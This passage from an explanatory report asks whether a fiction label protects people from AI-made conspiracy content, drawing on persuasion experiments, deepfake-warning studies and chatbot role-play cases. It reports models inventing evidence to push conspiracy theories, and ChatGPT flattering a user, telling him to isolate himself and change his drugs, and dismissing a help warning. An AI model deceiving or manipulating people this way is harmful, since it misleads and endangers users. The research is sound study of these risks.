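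Philip Graves, the Constantinople correspondent of *The Times*, exposed the copying in August 1921 by publishing passages from the *Protocols* beside matching passages from Joly's book, which a Russian émigré had given him. The exposure did not end belief in the *Protocols*. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler wrote that a newspaper's insistence that they were forged was the best proof that they were genuine. Militia publishers later treated Lewin's admission the same way.

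Readers of the *Protocols* never saw Joly's satire, so a clearer label on it would have made no difference. The modern equivalent would be asking a chatbot for a fictional tyrant's monologue and then attributing it to a real group.

Another of the forgery's sources did lose its fiction label. *Biarritz*, an 1868 German novel by Hermann Goedsche, includes a scene in which Jewish leaders plot in a Prague cemetery. In 1872 a Russian publisher issued the chapter as a pamphlet, with a note saying the story was fiction but had a basis in fact. By 1881 a French magazine had merged the characters' speeches into one and printed it, without the note, as a real address by a rabbi.

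### AI-made murders presented as true crime

The best-documented recent case of AI-made fiction circulating as fact is about murders rather than conspiracies. A YouTube channel called True Crime Case Files posted more than 150 videos about crimes that never happened. Larson's radio report *The biggest plot twist in a viral 'true crime' story?* (2025) identifies the channel's maker only as "John". According to Futurism, he wrote about half of each script and had ChatGPT write the rest. He also used AI for the pictures and the narrator's voice.

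His most successful video described the murder of an estate agent in Littleton, Colorado, by the victim's stepson. The Star's *A 'true crime' video about a man’s 'secret affair'* (2024) reported that the video had nearly two million views and 8,000 comments by the end of August 2024.

The videos carried no notice that the crimes were invented or that John had used AI, and the channel's name suggested the crimes were real. John had earlier made AI parodies of Hallmark romance films and labelled each one as AI-generated. He thought the most popular had got about 20 views, and he concluded that people wouldn't watch labelled videos.

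This comparison can't show how much the label reduced his views, because the parodies were also simpler and belonged to a different genre, and most new videos get few views anyway. John's conclusion still affected what he did next. He told Larson that the unlabelled crime videos earned him enough to live on, so he had a financial reason to leave the label off whether or not he was right about its effect.

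#### Who believed the videos

Some viewers took the Littleton murder for a real one. People sent tips about it to the *Denver Post*, and according to 404 Media's *A ‘True Crime’ Documentary Series Has Millions of Views*, some asked why the paper hadn't covered it. Writing to a newspaper takes effort, so these messages are better evidence of belief than a view or a like. Larson also reports that commenters believed the videos were real.

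None of this shows whether most viewers believed the story. Even if every comment had come from a different believer, those people would account for only about 0.4% of the views. Some people watch several times, others leave after a few seconds, and some of the rest may have noticed the stilted narration and kept watching for fun. The two million views show only that the story spread widely without a label.

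The video was also easy to check. Elizabeth Hernandez, the *Denver Post* reporter who looked into it, had worked at the paper when the murder supposedly happened and didn't remember it. She called several law enforcement officials, who quickly confirmed that the story was fake. Real murders leave police records, court files and news stories, so the lack of coverage was strong evidence against this one, but it would be much weaker evidence against a story of secret camps.

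John knew that every crime was invented, but his viewers could judge only from what he chose to show them. He defends the videos as "an absurdist art form" and a harmless alternative to true crime, because no real victims appear in them. He also argues that "true crime" is the name of a genre, not a claim that the events happened. The people who wrote to the *Denver Post* had not understood the phrase that way.

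YouTube eventually deleted the channel for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, not for presenting fiction as fact. John disputes this, saying all his characters were adults. He now releases the stories as podcasts, and other YouTube channels have copied the format. Luck reports in *AI adds cruel twist to 'true crime' genre* that invented crimes also attract millions of views on TikTok and Instagram.

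## GPT-4o arguing for conspiracy theories without a fictional frame

In experiments with GPT-4o, one conversation in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory as fact raised belief among undecided people by 12 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase by about two-thirds, and correcting its false claims afterwards reversed it.

### The experiments

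Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, describe four experiments with 3,996 Americans. The first three used GPT-4o and had 2,724 participants. They appeared in January 2026 under an earlier title, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, and the newer version gives slightly different estimates. Each experiment had the same basic steps:

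1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly chose whether the model would argue for the theory or against it.
3. The participant and the model discussed the theory by text. The participant could send up to ten messages.
4. The participant rated the theory again.

The average starting rating in the first experiment was 55. The researchers wanted undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs. If the model had argued for theories with sceptics and against them with believers, any difference in its success could have come from the people rather than the arguments. Someone who starts near the middle also has room to move either way. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

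The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard model. In both, the researchers allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. In the third, they used the standard model but told it to argue accurately.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
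| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. Its ordinary safeguards made little difference, as the standard model tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, the same share as the version without safeguards. The model did this without being asked for a story, though the instructions described the conversation as research on persuasion, which may have made it more willing.

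#### How large the effect was

Costello and colleagues put the 13.6-point rise at 1.19 standard deviations, over three times the average effect of a story on beliefs. That comparison is misleading because they recruited only undecided people, whose starting ratings were unusually close together, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. In a group that included firm believers and sceptics, the standard deviation might be 30 points, and the same rise would be 13.6 ÷ 30 = 0.45 standard deviations.

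Individual changes in belief also differed from the averages. In the first experiment, 7% of those who heard the case for their theory moved at least 40 points towards it, while 16% of those who heard the case against it moved at least that far away from it. Most of the misled participants became somewhat more open to the theory without becoming convinced.

A few participants' beliefs changed much more. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and invented evidence for it. By the end, the participant was 99% confident and was calling for people to stand up to those in power.

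Participants did not seem to notice that the model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for a theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it argued against one (3.84). They also said it gave them more new information when it argued for a theory, and they found it no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after those in which the model argued for a theory.

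### How a conversation differs from a story

None of these conversations had a fictional frame. The *X-Files* episode did, and it did not detectably raise belief, but it also contained few arguments for its plot, and its viewers had not picked the theory themselves. The comparison therefore does not show that fiction protects people.

A chatbot can also respond to the person it is talking to. Someone who doubts that FEMA could hide a camp can say so, and the model will answer. In a story, the engineer's daughter can raise only the objections the writer thought of. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that a conversation with an AI changed people's answers to reasoning questions much more than simply telling them which answer the AI thought was correct. But the simple statement contained no argument, so this doesn't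 show how a conversation compares with a persuasive text. The article about the Notre-Dame fire had a large effect on its readers without any conversation.

The focus on undecided people also limits the results. Firm sceptics might change their beliefs less, and a user who already believes in FEMA camps can't become much more convinced. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference.

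The gap between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it also varied by theory. It was widest for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job (38.7 points) and narrowest for a cover-up at Area 51 (18.3 points). People have argued about 9/11 for 25 years, so familiarity with a debate does not necessarily protect them from persuasion. In Adkins and Castle's experiment with *The Rainmaker*, by contrast, opinion moved least on the most debated policy. But that experiment was not limited to undecided people, and viewers with settled views on health care may account for the difference.

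### Misleading people with accurate statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", even when the theory was false. Another AI model checked its claims against live web sources. When the standard model argued for a theory, 22.8% of its claims were false without this instruction, compared with 5.9% with it.

Part of the drop in persuasion came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. The researchers read 60 of them and found that the model had often started by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

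In the other 85% of conversations, the model argued for the theory, and belief rose by nearly 8 points, about two-thirds of the rise the standard model produced when it was allowed to lie. By a rough calculation, this weaker persuasion explains a little over half of the drop from 11.9 points to 4.6. The conversations in which the model never argued for the theory explain the rest.

The remaining rise probably comes largely from paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. A model could write that the US government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, that some of its emergency plans are secret, and that FEMA keeps supplies at sites closed to the public. These statements are all accurate, but a reader could easily take them as evidence of secret camps.

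Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each experiment. Belief still rose in these, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points, so the model did not need many falsehoods to persuade people. The experiments did not randomly assign accuracy, so the comparison isn't a clean test. The model may have been more accurate about theories with more real evidence to draw on.

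Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, would be easy in fiction. Everything the invented engineer tells his daughter about the agency could be true, while the false conclusion comes from the plot.

### Corrections afterwards and labels beforehand

After the second rating, the researchers told the participants who had heard the case for their theory that the AI had misled them. In a second conversation, the model used the transcript of the first to rebut its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, it ended 3.2 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief in the theory about chemicals from aircraft had reached 99% dropped to 10%.

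The correction therefore more than reversed the average increase. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief in the first experiment and 12.9 below in the second. Those who were misled and then corrected ended about 6 and 10 points higher than that group. Some of the original persuasion may have survived, or rebutting individual claims may be less effective than making a full case against the theory. Participants gave their final rating straight after the correction, so it doesn't show how long the correction's effect lasts.

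A fiction label normally comes before the text and rebuts nothing, so it is a much weaker intervention than this correction.

Timing alone can matter. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people 36 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside and some saw it just after. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags:

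| When the tag appeared | Change in mistakes compared with no tag |
|---|---|
| After the headline | −25.3% |
| Alongside it | −8.6% |
| Before it | +6.6% in one experiment, −5.7% in the other |

Brashier and colleagues think a tag shown after a headline is easier to remember because it works as feedback on a judgment the reader has already made. A fiction label usually comes before the text, which is the least effective of the three positions, and it is vaguer than the word "false". But the study's participants had to rate every headline as they read it. People reading a story for pleasure make fewer deliberate judgments, so a note at the end might help them less.

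The explanation in a correction also seems to matter. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* summarises earlier research as suggesting that refutations work better than advance warnings, and that detailed refutations work better than one-sentence ones.

#### A warning that did work

Notices given in advance can reduce AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short notice that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The notices cut the change in people's views by 48%. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

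The chatbot warning worked much better than Marsh and Fazio's warning to students about errors in stories. It may have done so because it alerted people to possible manipulation, as the "fake" label did in Appel and Maleckar's experiment. A fiction label does not. If so, "this story was written to persuade you" would protect readers better than "this is a story", but nobody has compared the two.

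Orchinik and Rand measured views immediately after the conversation, so they can't tell whether the protection lasts. They also caution that the warning may work differently for conspiracy theories, because the political topics in their study had reasonable arguments on both sides.

### Newer models

GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four more recent ones on 1,272 people. The models had their normal safeguards, but the researchers again gave them permission to invent evidence. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, they did the following:

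| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried to persuade | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

Three of the models raised belief more than GPT-4o had. Claude had the largest effect although it made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini, which is another sign that persuasion doesn't depend on outright lies.

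GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so people came away believing the theory less. A powerful model can evidently resist a direct request to mislead, though the results for the other three show that not all models do. The experiment did not test whether GPT-5.2 would have made the same case in a short story. All four models have since had successors, so the figures are a poor guide to how current chatbots behave.

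#### What people would post

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published anything. Among participants who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Among those who heard Claude, Grok or Gemini argue for their theory, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points for each model, and none of the three increases was statistically significant.

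People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe privately. If so, many people persuaded by a chatbot will not spread the theory. This is less reassuring when someone asks for a conspiracy story in order to post it, because they have already decided to share it and may not believe it.

### Why AI arguments are persuasive

The quantity of information seems to be part of the answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in a series of experiments involving 6,923 people. In most of them, the persuaders tried to change people's views on UK policies, rated from 0 to 100. The AI models moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions.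 In a separate test, an AI was more than three times as effective as the fundraisers at raising real money for charity.

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters coached to compete with it. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

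Whether participants felt that GPT-4o had lied to them was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation. Jones and colleagues found something similar when they had an AI adviser argue for the wrong answer to every question. When people never learned the right answers, this adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an adviser that was always right. People learned to distrust the bad adviser when they got feedback after each question, but someone wondering whether FEMA has secret camps is unlikely to get such clear feedback.

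If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a short story could be less persuasive than a conversation of the same length, because many of its words describe characters and scenes. A user could avoid this by asking for a story that is mostly the engineer's speech. But "Murder at the Mall" changed readers' beliefs about psychiatric patients without arguing for the new beliefs, so stories may persuade in a way that depends less on the number of claims.

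The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. An effect was still detectable after one conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, but the result doesn't support the idea that persuasion grows over time. It doesn't test the sleeper effect, because these participants weren't given a label that they could later forget.

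### Persuasion in everyday use

All these experiments put people into a persuasive conversation, which may be rare in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot to use for everyday tasks over eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

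The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations for the open conversation and 0.034 for the covert persuasion.

One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Four in ten people in that group never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards the economy. But this doesn't fully explain the gap, because people whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances had over twice as many conversations mentioning basic income as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about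 basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

Neither obstacle applies when a user asks for a conspiracy story, because the user raises the subject and the model can spend the whole text on it. Someone who sees two sentences of the engineer's speech in a social media feed gets something closer to the covert chatbot's passing mention, so a short excerpt may have little effect even without its label.

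## AI-made videos and texts that carry a notice

Lawmakers often respond to persuasive AI-made content by requiring a notice on it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires people who publish deepfakes (AI-made videos, images or recordings that look or sound real) to disclose that they are artificial. Experiments on such notices bear on fictional framing because they test whether people can set aside something they know isn't real. But three kinds of notice are easy to confuse:

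- **An authorship notice** ("made by AI") identifies who or what produced the content. It is no reason in itself to disbelieve the content, since AI can write a perfectly accurate history of FEMA.
- **A fabrication warning** ("this video is a deepfake") means that what the content shows never happened.
- **A fiction label** ("a short story") means that the author invented at least part of the content, but not which part.

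In the experiments so far, warnings that a video is fabricated considerably weaken its influence but don't remove it. Notices that AI wrote a text have little effect on how persuasive an argument is, although they may make a story less persuasive.

### Warnings that a video is a deepfake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments with fake confessions. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a local official, John Carter, seems to admit on hidden camera that he took a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confess to eating meat. Carter and Palmer don't exist, and the researchers made the videos themselves so that nobody could have seen them before.

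Some participants first read a warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of what deepfakes are. In the Carter experiments, a control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether the person was guilty, from −3 to +3, where 0 meant "impossible to say", and explained their answer. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason:

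| Experiment | Participants | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, with warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 175 | – | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2 (bribe) | 275 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 (eating meat) | 223 | 87.5% | 56.0% | – |

The totals for the second and third experiments include people who watched a real video of an actor reading the same script. Only 34 to 75 people in each experiment saw the deepfake with this warning, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

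In the second experiment, the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's influence: the average guilt rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one and −0.29 in the control group. Appel and Maleckar's "fake" label removed nearly half of their story's effect, and the fiction labels in the earlier experiments had no detectable effect. However, about half of the people who were told that a confession was fake still used it as evidence.

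#### People who believed the warning

Some participants may have ignored the warning because they didn't believe it. The researchers therefore looked separately at those who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. Of these, 53.8% relied on the confession in the first experiment, 44.7% in the second and 50.0% in the third. (The figure for the second experiment includes people who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.)

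Believing the warning seems to have made little difference. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 warned participants who thought the video was a deepfake relied on it (54%), as did 12 of the 23 who didn't think so (52%). If people were treating the video as evidence about a real man, those who thought it was fake should have relied on it much less.

The invented scenario may explain this. There is no truth about John Carter's guilt outside the experiment, so some participants may have answered as if discussing a film, where a character can be guilty even though the actor isn't. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested such confusion. If so, the results overstate how much a known fake affects beliefs about real people. An experiment on the FEMA story could avoid the problem by asking about the real agency instead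 of whether the engineer was right.

#### Doubting real videos too

The general warning was only to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". It didn't make people more likely to think the video they saw was fake, but it lowered the average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real video. Like general warnings about errors in short stories, a general warning about deepfakes can make people more cautious without making them better at telling true from false.

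#### A fake witness

In the FEMA story, the engineer accuses other people instead of confessing. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this kind of accusation, each with 1,250 people in Britain. All participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness tells a podcast that a local politician was driving. The control group read only the briefing, which quotes the politician without suggesting that he was involved.

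The warning was stronger than Clark and Lewandowsky's because it added that the content was "likely to be false". It appears to have lowered guilt ratings by about 0.8 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, based on a rough calculation from the published statistics. Warned viewers still rated the politician guiltier than the control group did.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning reduced guilt ratings more when she was introduced as a doctor, probably because the video was more persuasive in that case. But even people who were warned and told about the fraud convictions were still influenced about half as much as people who were not warned and were told she was a doctor. This is some evidence that a fiction label and an untrustworthy narrator would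 not be enough to make the engineer's accusation harmless.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in their account of an event. The briefing named no other suspect, so viewers who rejected the witness's claim did not know who had caused the crash. A conspiracy story about a real event that people find poorly explained, such as the Kennedy assassination, may be hard to reject for the same reason. The camp story might be easier to reject because there is no unexplained event for it to explain.

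#### How a confession differs from a story

These results show that people can know something is fake and still be influenced by it, but they don't show how well a fiction label would work. The notices differ from fiction labels in several ways, some of which could make a fiction label more effective and others less.

A video confession persuades because it appears to show a person admitting something. If the footage is fake, it provides no evidence of that admission. A story can also argue for a general claim, and its arguments don't depend on the characters being real. A fiction label could therefore reduce a story's influence less than a deepfake warning reduces a confession's.

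On the other hand, unlike a short story, a video looks like a record of something that happened, and viewers put a lot of trust in what they see. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 32 of the 52 warned participants who thought the video was fake mentioned something about the video itself, such as visual defects, while 22 mentioned the warning. A fiction label could be more effective than a deepfake warning because readers of a story don't have to overcome the impression that they watched the event.

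Everything people knew about Carter and the politician also came from the researchers, whereas a story about FEMA would compete with or build on what readers already think of the government.

### Notices that AI wrote an argument

The main experiment on authorship notices used plain arguments about policy. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026, first released in 2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. All three groups in the study received the same set of messages, but one group was told that an "expert AI model" had written them, another that a human policy expert had, and the third was told nothing about the author.

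The messages raised support for the policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people told who the author was, 92.0% believed it, but the notice did not significantly change their support for the policy, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. Support was an estimated 0.11 points higher with the AI notice than with no notice, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points lower to 1.96 points higher. Even at the lower end of that range, the notice would have reduced the messages' effect by less than a fifth. This is much stronger evidence of little or no effect than any of the fiction-label experiments provide.

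The messages were accurate, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in them, and "expert" is close to a recommendation. Readers had no obvious reason to discount a sound argument because an AI had written it. A fiction label does give them some reason to doubt what they read, so this result doesn't show that labels in general don't work.

The result matters more for text that loses its fiction label. If someone posts the engineer's speech on a site that automatically marks AI-made text, readers will see "AI-generated" but not "fiction". These results suggest that the notice would do little to make the speech less persuasive.

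#### Conflicting results

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's opinion of a message doesn't reliably predict whether it changes their minds.

The evidence from conversations is also mixed. Gallegos and colleagues cite studies in which AI conversations changed people's beliefs by similar amounts whatever people were told about their partner. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and was more successful with those who thought they were talking to a human. Because the AI argued against the theories, the study can't show whether an authorship notice would protect people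 from an AI that promotes conspiracy theories.

#### A misleading article

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that used an AI-written article meant to mislead. The article argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that cutting taxes for companies and the rich benefits everyone. People pick up general claims like this from stories, so the study is closer to conspiracy fiction than the deepfake experiments are. In the second experiment, the article also cited invented experts and statistics, as a chatbot might when writing the engineer's speech. The final samples were 603 and 620 Americans.

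The article influenced readers about equally whether its listed author was "Alex Kennedy" or "ChatGPT". In the first experiment, ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it "can make mistakes" had no detectable effect when it appeared after the article. Other participants first read a passage explaining that AI can be biased and invent facts. The passage lowered their trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on them.

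In the second experiment, some people read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and summarized the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. A longer version of the passage about AI, shown before the article, reduced it by 0.25 standard deviations. That reduction was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two reductions. Only people who read both the passage and the correction showed no detectable influence from the article.

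The researchers think the passage alone failed because readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. Most readers of the camp story would likewise know too little to see what was wrong with it. A fiction label before the story might therefore work better with a note after it that there is no evidence for the camps. Nobody has tested this combination on a story.

### When "made by AI" means "fake"

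Authorship notices do reduce belief in pictures. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-made images, and compared several notices with no notice at all. Participants did an unrelated task before rating how much they believed each post's claims. In the first of two experiments, the notices had these effects:

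| Notice | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| "False" | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 |

In the second experiment, a notice that the image was AI-generated and "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

These results are consistent with those of Gallegos and colleagues if people consider what a notice implies. A photograph is good evidence of an event only if a camera took it, so labeling a realistic picture "AI-generated" effectively warns viewers that it is fabricated. The same label on a text doesn't weaken its argument, because an argument's strength doesn't depend on who wrote it.

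In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people doubted news headlines marked as AI-generated even when they were true, because they assumed that an AI had produced the whole story. If readers likewise took the label "fiction" to mean that everything in a text was false, it would keep them from believing the camp story, but they would also reject any true facts in it. The experiments with planted facts suggest that readers don't treat fiction this way, since they learned both true and false claims from short stories.

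### Stories written by AI

Nearly all the evidence about fiction in the earlier sections comes from stories that people wrote. In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) tested whether ChatGPT's stories have similar effects. In three experiments, they compared stories from earlier research with versions by ChatGPT (running on GPT-4). Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI generated* describes one story of about 1,100 words and two health stories of about 480.

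ChatGPT's versions were often as absorbing and persuasive as the human ones, and readers generally thought of fewer objections to them. Results from human-written stories are therefore a reasonable guide to AI-written ones. They could understate how persuasive current models are, since GPT-4 is several generations old.

The researchers also switched some of the author labels, so that some people thought an AI had written a human's story. Readers who thought the author was an AI were less absorbed, objected more and were less likely to adopt beliefs that matched the story. With the policy messages, by contrast, the author made no detectable difference. Absorption may be the reason, since it matters more to a story than to an argument, and people may find it harder to lose themselves in a story they think no person wrote. Appel and Maleckar's "fake" label also made readers less absorbed.

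*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research with a similar result. Readers were about 0.45 standard deviations less absorbed in stories set in the present if they thought an AI had written them, and the difference was smaller for science fiction. The camp story is set in the present, so a notice that an AI wrote it might weaken it more than a story about a government on Mars.

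In their own experiment, Appel and colleagues asked 380 people to read one of 200 short stories, half written by students and half by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's stories were less absorbing, apparently because they used fewer personal pronouns. GPT-3.5 is even older than GPT-4, and a user may be able to avoid this weakness by asking for a first-person narrator.

Telling readers that an AI wrote a story doesn't always lower their opinion of it. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and found that naming an AI as the author had no reliable effect on how creative, original or enjoyable people rated the story. But Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports on research in which readers judged creative writing more harshly if they thought an AI had produced it. Such ratings don't show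 whether a story changed anyone's beliefs.

None of these experiments varied whether readers thought an AI-written story was fiction. An experiment that did would need to vary the author and the genre separately, because people who ask a chatbot for a story know both that it is invented and that an AI wrote it. If they were hard to persuade, the fictional frame might not be the reason. Someone who later finds the same story on a website under a human name would not have whatever protection comes from knowing that an AI wrote it, even if it were still labeled fiction.

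## Chatbot role-play that users came to believe

Some people who began by writing fiction with a chatbot came to believe part of it, although a fictional frame, if it protects anyone, should protect people who asked for the story themselves. In the best-known cases, however, the user is not known to have agreed with ChatGPT that the conversation was fiction. ChatGPT's replies came to resemble a thriller or horror story, and the user took them as fact.

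### How a conversation differs from a finished story

Unlike a printed story, role-play has no set ending, and the chatbot can answer the user's doubts in character. Suppose a user plays the doubting daughter and the chatbot plays the retired FEMA engineer. After an hour, the user types "Are the camps real?" This could be the daughter's next line or the user's own question. If the chatbot answers as the engineer, it will say yes and perhaps offer a document as proof.

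Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls chatbots "improv machines" in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from August 2025. A chatbot bases each reply partly on the conversation so far, as an improvising actor builds on a scene. After hours of drama, it becomes less likely to advise the user to get some sleep and talk to a friend, because that advice fits the scene badly.

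### Eugene Torres and the simulation

Torres, a Manhattan accountant, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. According to The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), he and ChatGPT started discussing simulation theory in May. This is the idea that the world is a computer-generated copy, as in *The Matrix*. ChatGPT asked whether reality had ever seemed to glitch. He replied that it hadn't really, but that he sensed a wrongness about the world. ChatGPT soon told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within.

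The report does not mention Torres asking ChatGPT for a story or agreeing to role-play with it. He thought of ChatGPT as a powerful search engine. He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and asked how to escape. ChatGPT told him to change which drugs he took and to have little contact with other people, and he did both. He also asked whether he could fly from the top of the real 19-storey building he was in if he fully believed he could. ChatGPT replied that if he believed it "architecturally", he would not fall.

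When Torres accused ChatGPT of lying, it replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It said it had set out to break him, had done the same to 12 other people and was now committed to the truth. Torres believed this too, although the seemingly honest confession was a continuation of the story. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the newspaper that the chatbot was still being sycophantic, or telling the user what he wanted to hear.

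Torres also wrote that a message telling him to get help had appeared and then vanished. ChatGPT said this was the work of "the Pattern", which gave him a reason to dismiss the warning. By contrast, believers in *Report from Iron Mountain* had to decide for themselves that its author's confession was part of the cover-up.

Todd Essig, a psychologist who read some of the conversation, suggested that people don't realise a chatbot may have gone into a role-playing mode. If that happened here, Torres was reading fiction as information.

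Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objected that the article shows ChatGPT reinforcing Torres's beliefs but not causing them. The transcript can't show whether ChatGPT caused them, because nobody knows what Torres would have believed without the chatbot. It does show that Torres raised simulation theory and ChatGPT introduced the "Breakers".

### Geoff Lewis and the SCP Foundation

The case closest to a conventional conspiracy theory involves Geoff Lewis, whose investment firm Bedrock has backed OpenAI. In July 2025 he posted a video about a secret "non-governmental system". According to Futurism, he said it had harmed more than 7,000 lives and "extinguished" 12. He posted screenshots of ChatGPT's output to support his claims.

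Wilkins reports in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* that readers noticed the style resembled that of the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project whose members write horror stories as jargon-filled reports by a group that studies the paranormal. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard explained how this could happen. The project's website has over 30 million words, about 30 times as many as the Harry Potter books, and ChatGPT learned from text like it. A prompt that happens to use similar words will tend to draw a reply in that style. If the user then picks up the reply's vocabulary, the next reply will be even closer to that style.

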